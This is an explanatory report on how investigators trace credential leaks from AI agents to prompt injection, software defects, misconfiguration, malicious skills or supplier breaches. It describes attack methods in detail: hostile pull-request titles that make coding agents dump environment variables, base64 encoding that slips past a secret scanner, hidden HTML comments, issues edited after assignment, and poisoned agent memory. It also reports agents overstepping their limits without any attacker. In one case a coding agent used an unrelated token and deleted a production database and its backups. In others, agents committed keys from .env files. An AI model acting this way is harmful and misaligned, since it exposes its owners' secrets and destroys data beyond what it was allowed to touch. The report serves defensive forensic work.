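# Finding the cause of a credential leak in an AI agent system: prompt injection, software defect or misconfiguration

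## What has to be explained when an agent exposes a secret?

An AI agent is software that lets a language model carry out a task by choosing tools, such as a web search or a database query, and using what they return to pick its next step. Agents read mail, write code and query databases, and most of that work needs credentials, which are secrets that grant access. Credentials include passwords, private keys, API keys (strings that identify a caller to a web service) and OAuth tokens (which let one application act inside another on a user's behalf). A credential is exposed when it reaches a person, system or channel that should not have it, even if no one uses it.

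Ordinary software leaks secrets too, but a leak from an agent is harder to explain because the model's next action depends on all the text in front of it. The same key can be exposed by a software bug, by a sentence in a web page the agent reads, or by a model that passes it on while finishing a task, with no attacker involved.

### The parts of an agent, and where its secrets sit

The model only takes in text and produces text. The software around it, called the harness or runtime, runs its tool calls, holds permissions and approvals, and handles output. The harness also controls the context, which is all the text the model receives at one step, including instructions, documents and tool results. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes how the company's engineers added context resets to a harness because Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up tasks early as it neared its context limit.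 The context matters to an investigator because a secret in it can reappear in later output, and a hostile sentence in it can steer later actions.

Agents get many of their tools from programs called tool servers, often through a common standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The protocol's main software kits had close to half a billion downloads a month, according to the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog post announcing the July 28 version. A skill is an installable package of written instructions and scripts that an agent can follow and run. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, examined 17,022 skills from a public marketplace. They point out that many harnesses run skills directly on the user's machine, where a skill inherits the privileges of the host process, so nobody has to grant it a particular key.

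Credentials are often kept in environment variables, the named values that an operating system passes to a program when it starts. Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification, local tool servers should take their credentials from these variables, while servers reached over the web can use OAuth access tokens, which some program then has to store. Credentials are also kept in configuration files, especially .env, a plain-text file that many software projects have in their main folder. A tool server may also hold a second set of secrets. It has to authenticate itself to the services behind it with its own password, key or token, and the MCP specification does not cover how (Stack Overflow, 2026).

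Command arguments, the words typed after a command's name, can also expose a secret. According to TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026), a key typed into a terminal used to be fairly safe because developers rarely package and publish their shell histories. It is less safe when a coding assistant records the commands it sees or approves. Chen and colleagues found 77 skills that passed credentials through command arguments, process parameters or web addresses, where other programs on the machine may be able to read them.

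How close an agent is to credentials depends on the system's design. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* describes one arrangement in which the agent and the code it executes are "right next to your credentials", and another in which the code runs in a separate sandbox, away from them. Anthropic is advertising a product built on the second arrangement, but the difference does determine which secrets a misled or faulty agent can reach.

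### The links of an exposure

Docker, which sells software for isolating programs, describes an everyday case that involves no attacker. A developer asks an agent to connect a project to a web service. The project's .env file is *reachable*. The agent *reads* it to find the key's name, and the live value *enters the context*. The agent then writes the value into a configuration file or a test and commits it to the repository, so the secret *leaves by a channel*. If the repository is public, *an outsider can see it*, and *someone may use it* later.

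A secret can leak without passing through the model's context. *What Happens Locally, Leaks Globally* (2026) traces leaks inside the code of MCP servers, from a source such as a hardcoded key or an environment value to the point where the data leaves. It reports leakage risks in 1,317 servers, 12.4% of those surveyed. The figure covers private data in general and counts feasible paths in code, not actual thefts. The findings still show that a secret can go from *reachable* to *leaves by a channel* within one process.

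*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) divides the process into introduction, propagation, trigger, execution and persistence. Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues work for a company that sells a credential vault, and their stages are suited to designing a system. The propagation stage accounts for copies of the secret, which are easy to miss when a leak is described as a single chain of events. A key pasted into a chat may end up in the conversation history, logs, memory stores, generated code and error messages, so an investigator can find a real route out of the system that is not the one this secret took. The trigger stage groups together injected text, malicious tool responses and ordinary model error. That works for a designer, who wants to guard against all of them, but an investigator's main task is to tell them apart.

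### Starting from the last link

Investigators seldom see the chain of events as it happens. Often the first sign is its result, such as a strange login, an unexplained bill or a message from another company. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of production incidents in generative-AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the cases. The analysis covered incidents of every sort, so the share for credential leaks could be quite different.

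The first investigation of a break-in can miss exposed credentials, which may come to light only weeks later, when someone uses them at another company. This happened in spring 2026 to Context.ai, which sold an office suite whose AI agents could act in a user's other applications. According to Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026), the company found and stopped an intruder in its Amazon cloud environment in March, hired the forensic firm CrowdStrike and informed one customer it had identified as affected. On April 19, after hearing from the hosting company Vercel, it announced that the intruder had likely also taken OAuth tokens belonging to some of its consumer users and appeared to have used one to enter Vercel's Google Workspace. Vercel, as quoted in Help Net Security's *Vercel breached via compromised third-party AI tool* (2026), thought the compromise of the tool might affect hundreds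 of users across many organisations.

Tracing the intrusion back to its start was slow, and the results were partly wrong. In an earlier version of its analysis, the security company Trend Micro dated the start to around June 2024. In a later version, it said the intrusion began some twenty months after that, in about February 2026, with password-stealing malware at Context.ai. In both versions, the attackers went on to expose environment variables from some Vercel customers' projects. Those customers have a further chain of events to trace, starting with the secrets they had entrusted to Vercel. TechNadu's *Vercel Investigation Discovers More Compromised Accounts in Context.ai Breach* reports that Vercel also found a limited number of compromised customer accounts that appeared unrelated to this incident.

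An investigation can also start when unauthorised access has been detected but its cause and consequences are still unknown. In 2024 the AI platform Hugging Face detected unauthorised access to the secrets of its Spaces service, which hosts applications, and advised users to replace those secrets. Kenney and colleagues note that such access does not prove that the intruder took every secret or abused any.

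Sometimes an account is misused even though no credential has leaked. GitGuardian, a company that sells secret-detection software, discusses an incident called GitLost, in which a prompt injection made an agent use its existing repository access against its owner. Unexpected activity on an account looks much the same whether a thief has the key or an agent with a legitimate key is following a stranger's instructions, so it helps to check that a credential leaked before asking how.

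Who used the secret is a separate question from what exposed it. When The Hacker News (2026) reported on the Vercel breach, Vercel had not said who was behind it, but someone using the ShinyHunters persona had claimed responsibility and offered the data for $2 million. Confirming the attacker's identity would not explain how the token got out of Context.ai. Many people can copy a key from a public repository, so explaining how it got there does not identify who used it either.

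### The candidate causes

*Prompt injection* is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is indirect when the text arrives inside material that the agent reads, such as an email. The agent already has access to secrets, so the injected text only has to change which secret the agent reads and where the agent sends it.

A *software defect* is an error in the code or design of the harness, a tool server or a skill that makes it behave differently than intended. *Vulnerabilities in Cursor AI Coding Environment Expose Developers to Code Execution* (OECD, 2026) describes several severe defects in a popular coding tool that could let attackers run code on developers' machines and access API keys and session tokens. A *misconfiguration* is a setting, permission or placement of secrets, chosen or left in place by the deployer, that allows the exposure while the software works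 as built. Vercel's case probably involved one. At least one employee had signed up for the Context.ai suite with a work account and granted it "Allow All" permissions, and Vercel's settings appear to have let that grant apply to the company's Workspace.

In an *unprompted exposure*, the agent causes the damage by its own choice, without a hostile instruction. Docker's .env example is one. GitGuardian describes a more damaging case from April 2026 that involved no outsider. A coding agent working for the software firm PocketOS encountered a credential mismatch in a test environment, started to fix it, and found an API token in an unrelated file. The run ended with the production database and its backups deleted.

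A *malicious component* is a tool server or skill that someone built to steal. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, describes a hypothetical code formatter that also searches parent folders for .env files. Chen and colleagues found a real skill that offered weather forecasts while its script read the user's credential file and sent it to an attacker. Behaviour alone may not distinguish a malicious component from a defective one. In Chen and colleagues' tests, 91 skills leaked credentials both in normal use and under injected instructions. After reading the code and documentation, reviewers judged 72 of these skills malicious and 19 careless.

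The last kind is the *leak at a supplier*, where the secret leaks from a company that holds a copy, as happened at Context.ai. The customer's own agent may have behaved normally, and its logs may contain no sign of the leak.

The exposed credential needs replacing whatever the cause. But if the system is not repaired, the new key can leak the same way, and the cause also determines which other secrets may have leaked.

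| Cause | Where it acts in the chain | Repair | What else may be exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Reading; leaving by a channel | Remove the hostile text; limit what the agent can read and send after taking in outside material | Secrets within reach of any run that took in the same text |
| Software defect | Any link, often entry into the context or exit by a channel | Correct the code; delete stray copies | Secrets that the faulty version handled, for all its users |
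| Misconfiguration | Reachability; sometimes exit | Change the setting, narrow the permission or move the secret | Whatever the setting opened, from the day it took effect |
| Unprompted exposure | Reading; leaving by a channel | Put the secret out of reach; require approval for risky actions | Secrets within reach in similar tasks |
| Malicious component | Reading and exit, often inside its own process | Remove the component; check the machine for anything it left behind | Everything the component could read since installation |
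| Leak at a supplier | Exit from the supplier's systems | Revoke the access granted to the supplier | Every token and secret that the supplier held |

A fix for one cause of a leak can do little about another. Kenney and colleagues scored eight threats, on a scale that runs to 25, before and after a vault takes over an agent's credentials. The score for secrets pasted into prompts fell from 25 to 4 and the score for indirect prompt injection from 25 to 12, but the score for an over-privileged connection fell only from 20 to 15, because a vault does not limit what a valid token may do. These scores are the judgement of people who are selling a vault, so the small reductions are more believable than the large ones.

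The causes can also act together, as a stolen token and a broad permission seem to have done at Vercel.

### System, contextual and cognitive factors

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) gives the most developed scheme for sorting such causes. It draws on aviation and other fields in which investigators treat an accident as the end of a chain of causes, from an organisation's practices to an individual's slip. For agents, it proposes three kinds of factor.

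System factors stay the same from one use of the agent to the next. They are the training data and feedback, learning methods, system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and scaffolding (roughly the harness, in this report's terms). Contextual factors are specific to a deployment or task, and include how someone defined the task, which tools the agent had and what information it met. Cognitive errors are failures of observation, understanding, decision-making or action. They are closest to the harm, but they arise from system and contextual factors. Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive" to describe observable flaws in behaviour, without implying a human-like mind.

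In this scheme, prompt injection is a contextual factor because it arrives in the information the agent receives or in a tool's description. The weak filtering that let it through is a system factor, and the agent's compliance is a cognitive error. A software defect is a system factor if it is in the harness and a contextual factor if it is in a tool, so a logging bug would change category if a developer moved the function from the harness to a tool server. Misconfiguration is mostly a contextual factor, classed as excessive tool access, but a badly written system prompt is a system factor. Unprompted exposure is chiefly a cognitive error in decision-making, usually made possible by a secret the agent could reach. A supplier's leak has no obvious category because it can happen without any action by the agent.

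Ezell and colleagues acknowledge that the line between system and context can blur, and they advise putting a factor wherever it best points to a remedy. That is sensible for prevention but less helpful for finding the cause of a past incident, because the label "contextual" covers hostile text, a faulty tool and an over-generous permission. They apply the scheme to EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot through which a malicious email could make the assistant disclose confidential data, and find all of the scheme's three kinds of factor. They present the scheme as a source of hypotheses, which an investigator then has to test against activity logs, system documentation and information about the tools. The public advisories on EchoLeak did not contain enough of this information to determine, for instance, whether Copilot had failed to recognise the hidden commands as hostile or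 had recognised them and complied anyway.

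## How does prompt injection expose a credential, and what traces does it leave?

An indirect injection works because the model cannot reliably distinguish its real instructions from an outsider's text in the same context. That text might be a support ticket, a web page or a comment on someone's code. The injection can succeed even when all the software involved is working as designed.

### From planted text to a delivered secret

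The attacker first puts the text where the agent will find it. The hosting platform usually records who posted the text and when, and may keep earlier versions. But another company often holds those records, or the attacker controls the page.

The harness then adds the text to the context, either in the prompt or as a tool result. A trajectory log, the record of an agent's run, can preserve the text at this stage. It contains user requests, tool calls, tool results and sometimes the model's stated reasoning. The injection point is the log entry where the hostile text first entered the context. Some logs record only that the agent opened a certain ticket, which identifies the source but not the words the agent received.

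Next, the model requests a tool call that its task does not need. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research team, built an investment assistant and attacked it in nine ways. One attack made the assistant's code tool search a folder shared with the host machine for credential files. Another made it fetch an access token from the cloud provider's metadata service, which supplies them to programs on a cloud machine. A trajectory log should show both calls with their arguments, and a network log might show the second even if the trajectory log is lost. The attacker in these tests was the assistant's user, so the hostile text would be in the user requests, not in a tool result.

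Finally, the secret leaves through a channel that the agent is allowed to use, such as a reply, a comment, a code commit or a web request. The message can be the best record of this step. A proxy or firewall may also have logged the traffic, though usually not its contents.

### Comment and Control

*Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (Guan, 2026) describes an attack on three coding agents that takes place entirely on GitHub, the site where many programmers store and discuss code. Security researcher Aonan Guan first found the vulnerability in an Anthropic tool, then tested the other agents with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University.

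The attack uses GitHub pull requests, which propose changes to a project's code, and issues, which report bugs or request features. On public projects, outsiders can usually open both. The agents run in GitHub Actions, a service that starts automated jobs on a temporary machine in response to events in a project. The project's maintainers supply the jobs with credentials, including the key that model usage is billed to.

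| Agent | Where the hostile text was | What started the run | Where the credentials came out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review | Title of a pull request | The opening of the pull request | A comment on the pull request, and the job's log |
| Google's Gemini CLI Action | Title of an issue, and comments below it | Activity on the issue | A public comment on the issue |
| GitHub's Copilot Agent | An invisible part of an issue | A maintainer's decision to assign the issue to Copilot | A file in a new pull request |

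Anthropic's tool reviews pull requests for security flaws. Its harness copied the pull request's title into the prompt unchanged, and Guan wrote a title that told the agent to run commands. The agent listed the machine's running processes with their environment variables and reported the output as a security finding. The harness posted the finding as a comment, which contained an Anthropic API key and a GitHub token. The output also went into the job's log, which Guan calls the stealthier route because an attacker can collect the credentials there without leaving anything visible in the conversation.

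The attack on Gemini used a hostile title followed by escalating comments, including a passage made to look like trusted content. Gemini then published its own API key. This kind of escalation helps an investigator because each attempt is a separate post with its own timestamp and author.

Copilot had three further protections. A filter removed secrets from the environment of the commands it ran, a scanner checked its commits for recognisable tokens, and a firewall limited which sites it could reach. The filter did not cover other processes on the machine, including a tool server, and Copilot's commands could read their environment variables. Copilot saved these variables to a file in base64, an encoding that hides the prefixes the scanner looks for, and committed it. The firewall allowed the upload because it was going to GitHub. The file was 158 kilobytes, and Guan recovered four credentials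 from the tool server's entry alone.

The Copilot version leaves a fairly good trail. According to GitHub's documentation, the agent's commits carry a signature, name the person who assigned the task as co-author and link to the session log. But a search of the repository for the stolen token would find nothing, because the file contains the token only in encoded form.

These were researchers' demonstrations, and at least one depended on a setting. By default, GitHub Actions withholds secrets from pull requests from a fork (an outsider's copy of the project), but Guan notes that some projects use triggers that supply them anyway. In a real leak of this kind, the trigger is worth checking early, because the deployer's choice of trigger may be part of the cause.

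All three companies confirmed the findings, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*. Anthropic rated the problem critical, at 9.4 out of 10, paid $100 and blocked the command that lists processes. Anthropic's documentation, *Claude Code Security Reviewer*, warns that the tool is "not hardened against prompt injection attacks" and should review only trusted pull requests. Google paid $1,337. Guan told SecurityWeek that Google had added warnings to Gemini's system prompt but had not changed the agent's tools.

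GitHub first closed the report as a known issue that it could not reproduce. Guan replied with code from Copilot showing that GitHub had built the filter to prevent this exposure. GitHub reopened the report, paid $500 and described the exposure as a "previously identified architectural limitation".

Guan argues that blocking individual commands cannot solve the problem because other commands can read the same data. This is plausible, but Guan did not attempt a full bypass of Anthropic's fix.

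*Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds* (Lyons, 2026) reports that none of the three companies published an advisory or assigned a CVE, an identifier in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Guan told Lyons that some users were still running vulnerable versions. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* points out that scanners relying on CVEs will not flag those versions. A clean vulnerability scan is therefore weak evidence that no injection occurred.

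### Text that changes or disappears

Attackers often control the first piece of evidence. Lyons writes that after a credential theft through Claude Code Security Review, the attacker can change the pull request's title back to something ordinary, close the pull request and delete the bot's message.

*Copilot or Coconspirator*, by the security researcher adnanthekhan, describes a flaw that let an attacker give Copilot hostile instructions the maintainer had no chance to see beforehand. GitHub fixed it in July 2025. The attacker opened a harmless issue and waited for a maintainer to assign it to Copilot. Within seconds, the attacker edited the issue before Copilot read it, then restored the original wording and deleted the revision. A maintainer who checked the issue before or after the attack would have seen an ordinary feature request. The effects were harder to erase, because Copilot had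 planned and committed an automated job that no one had visibly requested.

Copies of deleted text may survive elsewhere. In July 2025 someone planted a hostile prompt in Amazon's coding assistant, Amazon Q. The token used in that attack was not stolen by injection, but the case shows that deleted records can be recovered. Zenity Labs' *Reconstructing a timeline for Amazon Q prompt infection* traces the attacker's activity back to an issue that was no longer on GitHub but was still in GH Archive, a public record of events on the site. The forensic procedure in *Claude Code transcript* (2026) also includes recovering commits by their identifiers and searching the Wayback Machine for deleted pages. These methods work for public projects. An email or a ticket in a private system has no public copy, so the investigator depends on the agent's log and the host's backups.

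### Text that people cannot see

A page can contain text that a browser does not display but a model still receives. Guan hid the instructions to Copilot in an HTML comment, part of the page's source that GitHub does not show to readers. SecurityWeek describes a similar attack on Copilot Chat by a researcher named Mayraz, in which hidden comments could make the assistant encode material from private repositories and attach it to a link. In one version, the user's click on the link sent the data, so a traffic log would show a person opening a web address.

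Sources disagree about whether HTML comments reach Copilot. According to GitHub's documentation, its agent never receives them. Trail of Bits' *Prompt injection engineering for attackers* (2025) also found that GitHub removed them, and used a different kind of invisible markup that got through. Yet Guan's attack worked, and GitHub paid for the report in March 2026. The filter may have changed, or it may not have covered every route. An investigator should not rule out hidden text based on a vendor's documentation alone. The page's raw source is better evidence, and the text recorded in the agent's log is the best of the three.

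### Injections that wait

Some agents have long-term memory, notes that the harness saves in one session and adds to the context in another. A hostile web page can lead an agent to save a false rule, which the agent may follow weeks later during an unrelated task. The instruction then comes from the agent's own memory, perhaps next to the user's real preferences, and the log of the later session doesn't contain the hostile page.

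The Next Web reports that attackers altered the memory of a purchasing agent, at a company it does not name, so that the agent's approval limit appeared to be $500,000 instead of $10,000. The agent approved $5 million in fraudulent orders before anyone noticed. No credential leaked, but attackers could expose one in the same way by planting a false rule in an agent's memory about where to send an access key.

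To trace a delayed injection, an investigator needs the memory entry, the time the agent saved it and the log of that session. If the memory store overwrites old entries or does not record their source, the investigator may be unable to tell where the injected text came from. Unit 42's tests assumed that nothing carried over from earlier sessions, which is a reasonable simplification for an experiment. An investigator who collects only the log of the session in which the credential leaked makes the same assumption, usually without checking it.

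An injection and the leak it causes can happen in different runs even when the agent has no memory. From December 2025 to February 2026, the coding tool Cline used an agent to sort incoming GitHub issues. In *Clinejection*, adnanthekhan shows that a hostile issue title could make the agent install an attacker's package, which could then plant files in a cache shared by the project's automated jobs. At about 2 a.m. UTC, a separate job would load those files and expose the tokens for publishing new versions of Cline. That job doesn't use a model, so the agent's log would end with the package installation, hours before the theft.

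Someone seems to have tampered with Cline's cache, and on February 17 someone released an unauthorised version using a publishing token that Cline had failed to revoke. According to adnanthekhan, the issue-sorting agent is the most obvious way in, but the intruder's first step is unclear. The credential leak was therefore real and probably began with a prompt injection, though this is unproven.

### Output that looks like normal work

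Even a complete log can make a hostile command look harmless. When adnanthekhan reproduced the first step of the Cline attack, the model briefly described the hostile command in the log as installing a helper package. The address in the command also appeared to belong to Cline's repository, although it could lead to code in an outsider's fork. A reviewer who skimmed the descriptions would probably have missed the attack.

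In *Pwning Agentic AI Part I*, Park, who works for a security vendor, describes an agent that reads support tickets and posts a company's authentication tokens in a public customer thread. The agent uses its own account and approved tools, so according to Park the audit log shows only routine operations. This is true mainly of logs that record only which account used which tool. A log that also kept the database query and the text of the post would show the agent reading a table of tokens to answer a customer.

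The secret may also leak in an altered form. Microsoft (2026) tested another Anthropic tool, Claude Code GitHub Action, with instructions that presented the theft as a compliance review and had the model remove the start of the key. GitHub's secret scanner missed the shortened key. The job's log still recorded the agent opening a system file that lists environment variables, and the transcript contained the full key returned by that read. In such cases, searching for the unusual file read is likely to work better than searching outgoing messages for the credential.

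### The signature, and the parts that are often missing

The evidence for an injection is strongest when a log shows hostile text entering the context, then the agent making a call unrelated to its task that fetches or carries the secret, then the secret reaching a place the attacker can read. Coincidence is hard to believe if the text also names the file the agent then opened or asks for the encoding used to send the secret.

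The hostile text is often missing, because someone deleted it or because the log never stored what the agent read. Without that text, investigators may be unable to tell whether an injection prompted the call or the agent exposed the credential unprompted. The record of the call may also be missing if the harness logged only final answers or if, as in the Cline attack, the theft happened in a job that the agent did not run. Proof that an attacker received the credential is even rarer, because anyone can read a public comment or download a public file, and the project's owner usually cannot see who did. The first sign may be someone using the credential.

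Sometimes the hostile text is the only evidence an investigator has. Microsoft began its research after seeing injection attempts in public repositories that used agents from several vendors, and it believes one attacker was using a fork to test which instructions worked. A busy project could easily have a failed injection and an unrelated credential leak in the same week.

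## How do software defects expose a credential without any hostile instruction?

A software defect can expose a credential while the agent does exactly what its user asked. These defects are mostly familiar. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (2026) classifies 295 security advisories about packages related to language models. Code injection and command injection are among the most common weaknesses, as in ordinary software, and the survey identifies no weakness unique to language models. In an agent, however, a message that a programmer once printed to a private screen may enter a model's context, often on another company's computers.

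### Secrets printed into the context

Programs print messages to standard output, a stream that a developer normally reads in a terminal window. A developer writing a skill may print an access token to check that a login worked, then forget to remove that line of code. *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) explains that an agent's harness captures what the skill prints, including its error messages, and inserts it into the context.

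Chen and colleagues found a Google Workspace skill that printed two OAuth tokens, one for access and one for obtaining new access tokens. This put the tokens in the agent's context without any attack, but getting them out took a second step. In the researchers' sandbox, that step was an indirect injection, but a user could have the same effect by asking to see the skill's output or sharing the conversation with a colleague. The two steps can happen hours apart and have different causes, so an investigator should date them separately.

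A tool server can expose a credential without printing it. *What Happens Locally, Leaks Globally* points out that an MCP server passes back whatever its code returns, which can include an error message containing a password. The server's code contains no outgoing web request at that point, so a reviewer who searches for one will miss the leak.

An investigator can recognise this kind of defect in a trajectory log because the secret first appears in a tool result, after a call that suited the task and did not ask for a credential. When an agent exposes a secret by its own choice or because of an injection, the log more often contains an earlier step where the agent opened a credential file or listed the environment variables. This comparison only works if the log kept the full tool results.

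As a second check, an investigator can run the skill's script without a model, using a dummy token, and see whether the token appears in the output. *When Agents Fail* (Islam, Ayon and colleagues, 2026), a study of 1,268 bugs in agent software, notes that bugs in agents are harder to reproduce because the same input can produce different outputs. A forgotten print statement is easier to reproduce because the test doesn't need a model.

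### Secrets in arguments, logs and temporary files

Other defects leave the secret on the machine, where it may never enter the model's context. *What Happens Locally, Leaks Globally* describes a server that writes the entire authentication header for its web requests, including the token, to a debug log. This happens only if someone has turned on debug logging, so the investigator needs to check the logging level at the time as well as the code. The investigator also needs to know whether the company forwards its logs to a central system, where many more people may be able to read them.

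In that survey, 1,110 of the 1,317 servers with a leakage risk printed or logged a value that appeared to be a credential. The detector found only 43 servers in which a sensitive value in memory flowed into a web request, a tool result or another outside channel, and 10 in which the contents of a sensitive file did. Some of these may be harmless. In one of the paper's case studies, a server puts an API key for Brave, a search company, in the header of its outgoing requests. If those requests go to Brave, the server is just logging in. The researchers checked 200 flagged servers by hand and confirmed 192, but their definition of a leak seems to include cases like this one.

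A password passed as a command argument leaves a less durable trace, because it appears in the operating system's list of running processes only while the command runs. After that, the investigator depends on a system audit log or on the harness's own record of the command, which is another copy of the password.

Temporary files last longer, but they are often gone before an investigator can examine them. Chen and colleagues describe a skill for packaging Mac applications that wrote a 4096-bit private key to a file in /tmp, a folder that all programs on most Unix systems can read. Anyone who copied the key before the skill deleted it could have signed software as the developer. If the file survives, its timestamps show when the skill wrote it, but there is rarely a record of who read it unless someone had already turned on file auditing. An investigator can often establish that a secret was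 readable, and for how long, but not whether anyone took it.

### Answers delivered to the wrong user

A tool server with many users has to keep track of which response belongs to which user. If it mixes them up, one user's data can end up in another user's agent while both agents behave normally.

The official TypeScript software kit for MCP had a flaw of this kind. OSV's *CVE-2026-25536* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, lists versions 1.10.0 to 1.25.3 as affected. The advisory reproduced in Docker Scout's *CVE-2026-25536* describes the mechanism. Each client numbers its requests from 0, and the server uses the number to find the connection on which to send the answer. The kit handles connections through an object called a transport. If several clients share one transport, two requests can carry the same number at the same time.

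Suppose Ana's agent sends its request number 5 and, before the answer is ready, Ben's agent sends its own request number 5. The server replaces Ana's connection with Ben's in its list, so Ana's answer goes to Ben's agent. If the answer contains a password, Ben's agent now has it in its context.

A second version of the flaw occurs when a program connects one server object to several transports. Progress messages, and sometimes final answers, can then go to a client that connected later. In some cases, the client that made the request receives nothing and times out.

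An investigator cannot tell from the version number alone whether a server leaked. Both forms of the flaw need at least two clients, and a server that creates new objects for each request was never affected. Version 1.26.0 raises an error when a program tries to reuse these objects, so the investigator can test for sharing by upgrading a copy of the old server. If the copy starts to fail with that error, the old server was sharing objects, but this does not show that any particular answer went to the wrong client.

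To confirm this, the investigator would want a server log showing two overlapping requests with the same number from different clients. The recipient's trajectory log would be even better, if it showed a tool result that didn't fit the call before it. But the recipient is a stranger and may not have noticed. The victim's log may show only a timeout, or nothing unusual.

The advisory describes a vulnerability and reports no theft. Asana, which makes project management software, had an actual incident in 2025, although it involved customer data in general rather than credentials specifically. Asana released its MCP server on May 1 and discovered a bug in it on June 4. The company warned customers that the bug might have let other users of the server see some of their information, according to a notice quoted by UpGuard (2025). That information included comments and uploaded files, according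 to Nudge Security's *Asana MCP server data exposure incident* (2025). People sometimes put passwords in comments and files, so a customer would have had to treat any password there as possibly exposed.

UpGuard found no indication that other users had viewed the data. TechRadar's *Asana admits one of its AI features might have exposed your data* reports that the platform leaked data for a month, but Asana's notice supports only that leaks were possible during that month. Lyons reported that Asana's incident report gave no details of the coding error, so outsiders cannot tell whether it resembled the flaw in the TypeScript kit.

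The Asana case also shows how little evidence a customer may have. The company's public status page first described the interruption as maintenance, on June 5, and did not mention a bug until June 16, according to the copy in IsDown's *Outage in Asana* (2025). A customer trying to explain a leaked password between those dates would have seen nothing suspicious there. Asana later let customers request logs and metadata for their MCP users, but it also asked them to delete any data that belonged to someone else. Deletion was a reasonable way to protect privacy, but the recipients' copies may have been the best evidence of what had crossed between accounts.

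### Restrictions that the software does not enforce

An agent's harness may accept a user's rule against reading .env files but fail to apply it everywhere. For example, it might check the rule when the agent uses its file-reading tool but not when the agent prints the same file with a shell command. The result can look as if the user forgot to set the rule. GitHub's environment filter for Copilot had a similar gap because it did not cover other processes on the machine, although researchers needed an injection to exploit it.

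To establish this kind of defect, an investigator needs the settings as they were during the run and a log entry showing that the forbidden action succeeded. The current settings file isn't enough, because someone may have added the rule after the leak. The investigator also needs the approval records, since a user may have allowed an exception. If the log only marks the action as "allowed", the investigator can't tell from it whether the harness misread the rule or never checked it.

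The software's documentation then helps to separate a defect from a misconfiguration. If it states that the rule covers shell commands, the harness is defective. If it states that the rule covers only the file-reading tool, the harness worked as documented and the user relied on the wrong setting. In either case, the investigator can repeat the forbidden call with the same software version and settings and a dummy secret.

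A clean result from a code scanner does not rule out such a defect. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) tests two widely used scanners on 217 past advisories from the repository of OpenClaw, an AI agent that runs on the user's own machine. With existing rules, one scanner detected 21.7% of the flaws and the other 13.8%. Rules written for agent software raised these figures to 66.8% and 75.1%, so the better scanner still missed about a quarter of the flaws.

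Finding a known vulnerability on the machine does not show that it caused the leak. Li and colleagues examined all 48,682 skills on ClawHub, a large public marketplace, and found 1,555 that depended on a package version with a known vulnerability. The agent's input could reach the vulnerable function in only 3.0% of those skills.

### How skills behaved in ordinary and hostile runs

Chen and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on how often skills have such flaws. They randomly sampled 17,022 of the 170,226 skills on the marketplace SkillsMP on February 12, 2026. They searched the sampled skills' code and written instructions for risky handling of credentials, then ran the 3,156 skills that the search flagged.

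The researchers ran each candidate skill in its own container with Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code and recorded network traffic, file changes and printed output. They planted mock credentials in environment variables, configuration files and command arguments. Each credential contained a marker unique to the skill being tested, so they could trace any copy that appeared elsewhere.

The researchers ran each candidate skill three times on an ordinary task taken from its description, and three times with hostile text in the material it processed. They kept a skill for review if it showed signs of a leak in at least two ordinary runs or at least one hostile run. They required two ordinary runs to filter out chance results, but only one hostile run because a single successful attack is enough to demonstrate a weakness.

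This left 1,427 skills. Three reviewers compared what each skill did with its documented purpose and labelled the skill benign, vulnerable or malicious.

| Ordinary runs with signs of a leak | Hostile runs with signs of a leak | Skills | Vulnerable | Malicious | Benign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 of 3 | 1 or more of 3 | 237 | 237 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 or 3 of 3 | 1 or more of 3 | 91 | 19 | 72 | 0 |
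| 2 or 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1,099 | 181 | 11 | 907 |
| Total | | 1,427 | 437 | 83 | 907 |

The researchers therefore counted 520 affected skills, 3.1% of the sample. They attribute 437 to negligence and 83 to malice.

Only 200 of the 437 negligent skills leaked in at least two ordinary runs. The other 237 leaked mainly under attack, and the reviewers labelled all of them vulnerable. That label doesn't show whether the hostile text triggered a flaw in the skill's code or the model obeyed the text and revealed a key within reach. This group would also include a skill that leaked once in three ordinary runs and once in three runs under attack, although that result is no evidence that the hostile text made a difference.

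Chen and colleagues also write that 466 of the 520 skills leak credentials "during normal execution". Only 283 of the affected skills, including the malicious ones, met the threshold for ordinary runs. At least 183 of the 466 must therefore have leaked in at most one ordinary run, so "normal execution" probably includes ordinary tasks whose material contained hostile text.

Most of the 1,099 skills in the third row were benign because they were sending a credential to a service that needed it, and the sandbox could not tell an authorised login from a theft. Most of the cases the reviewers disagreed on were in this group. Oddly, these skills regularly sent a credential in ordinary runs but showed no leak in hostile runs of the same workflow, perhaps because the hostile count included only leaks that the hostile text provoked. An investigator who borrows this design needs to count the same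 event in both sets of runs to isolate the effect of the text.

The 437 negligent skills contained 1,371 issues. Of these, 1,007 involved debug messages or similar output, across 352 skills. Another 249 were credentials written directly into a skill's code or documentation. The rest were 110 cases of insecure handling, such as passing a password in an argument, and five leftover files or similar traces.

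After developers deleted hardcoded credentials from their skills' repositories, the researchers found the same credentials in more than 50 independent copies. An investigator should therefore examine the copy that was installed at the time of the leak, because the current public version may no longer contain the credential.

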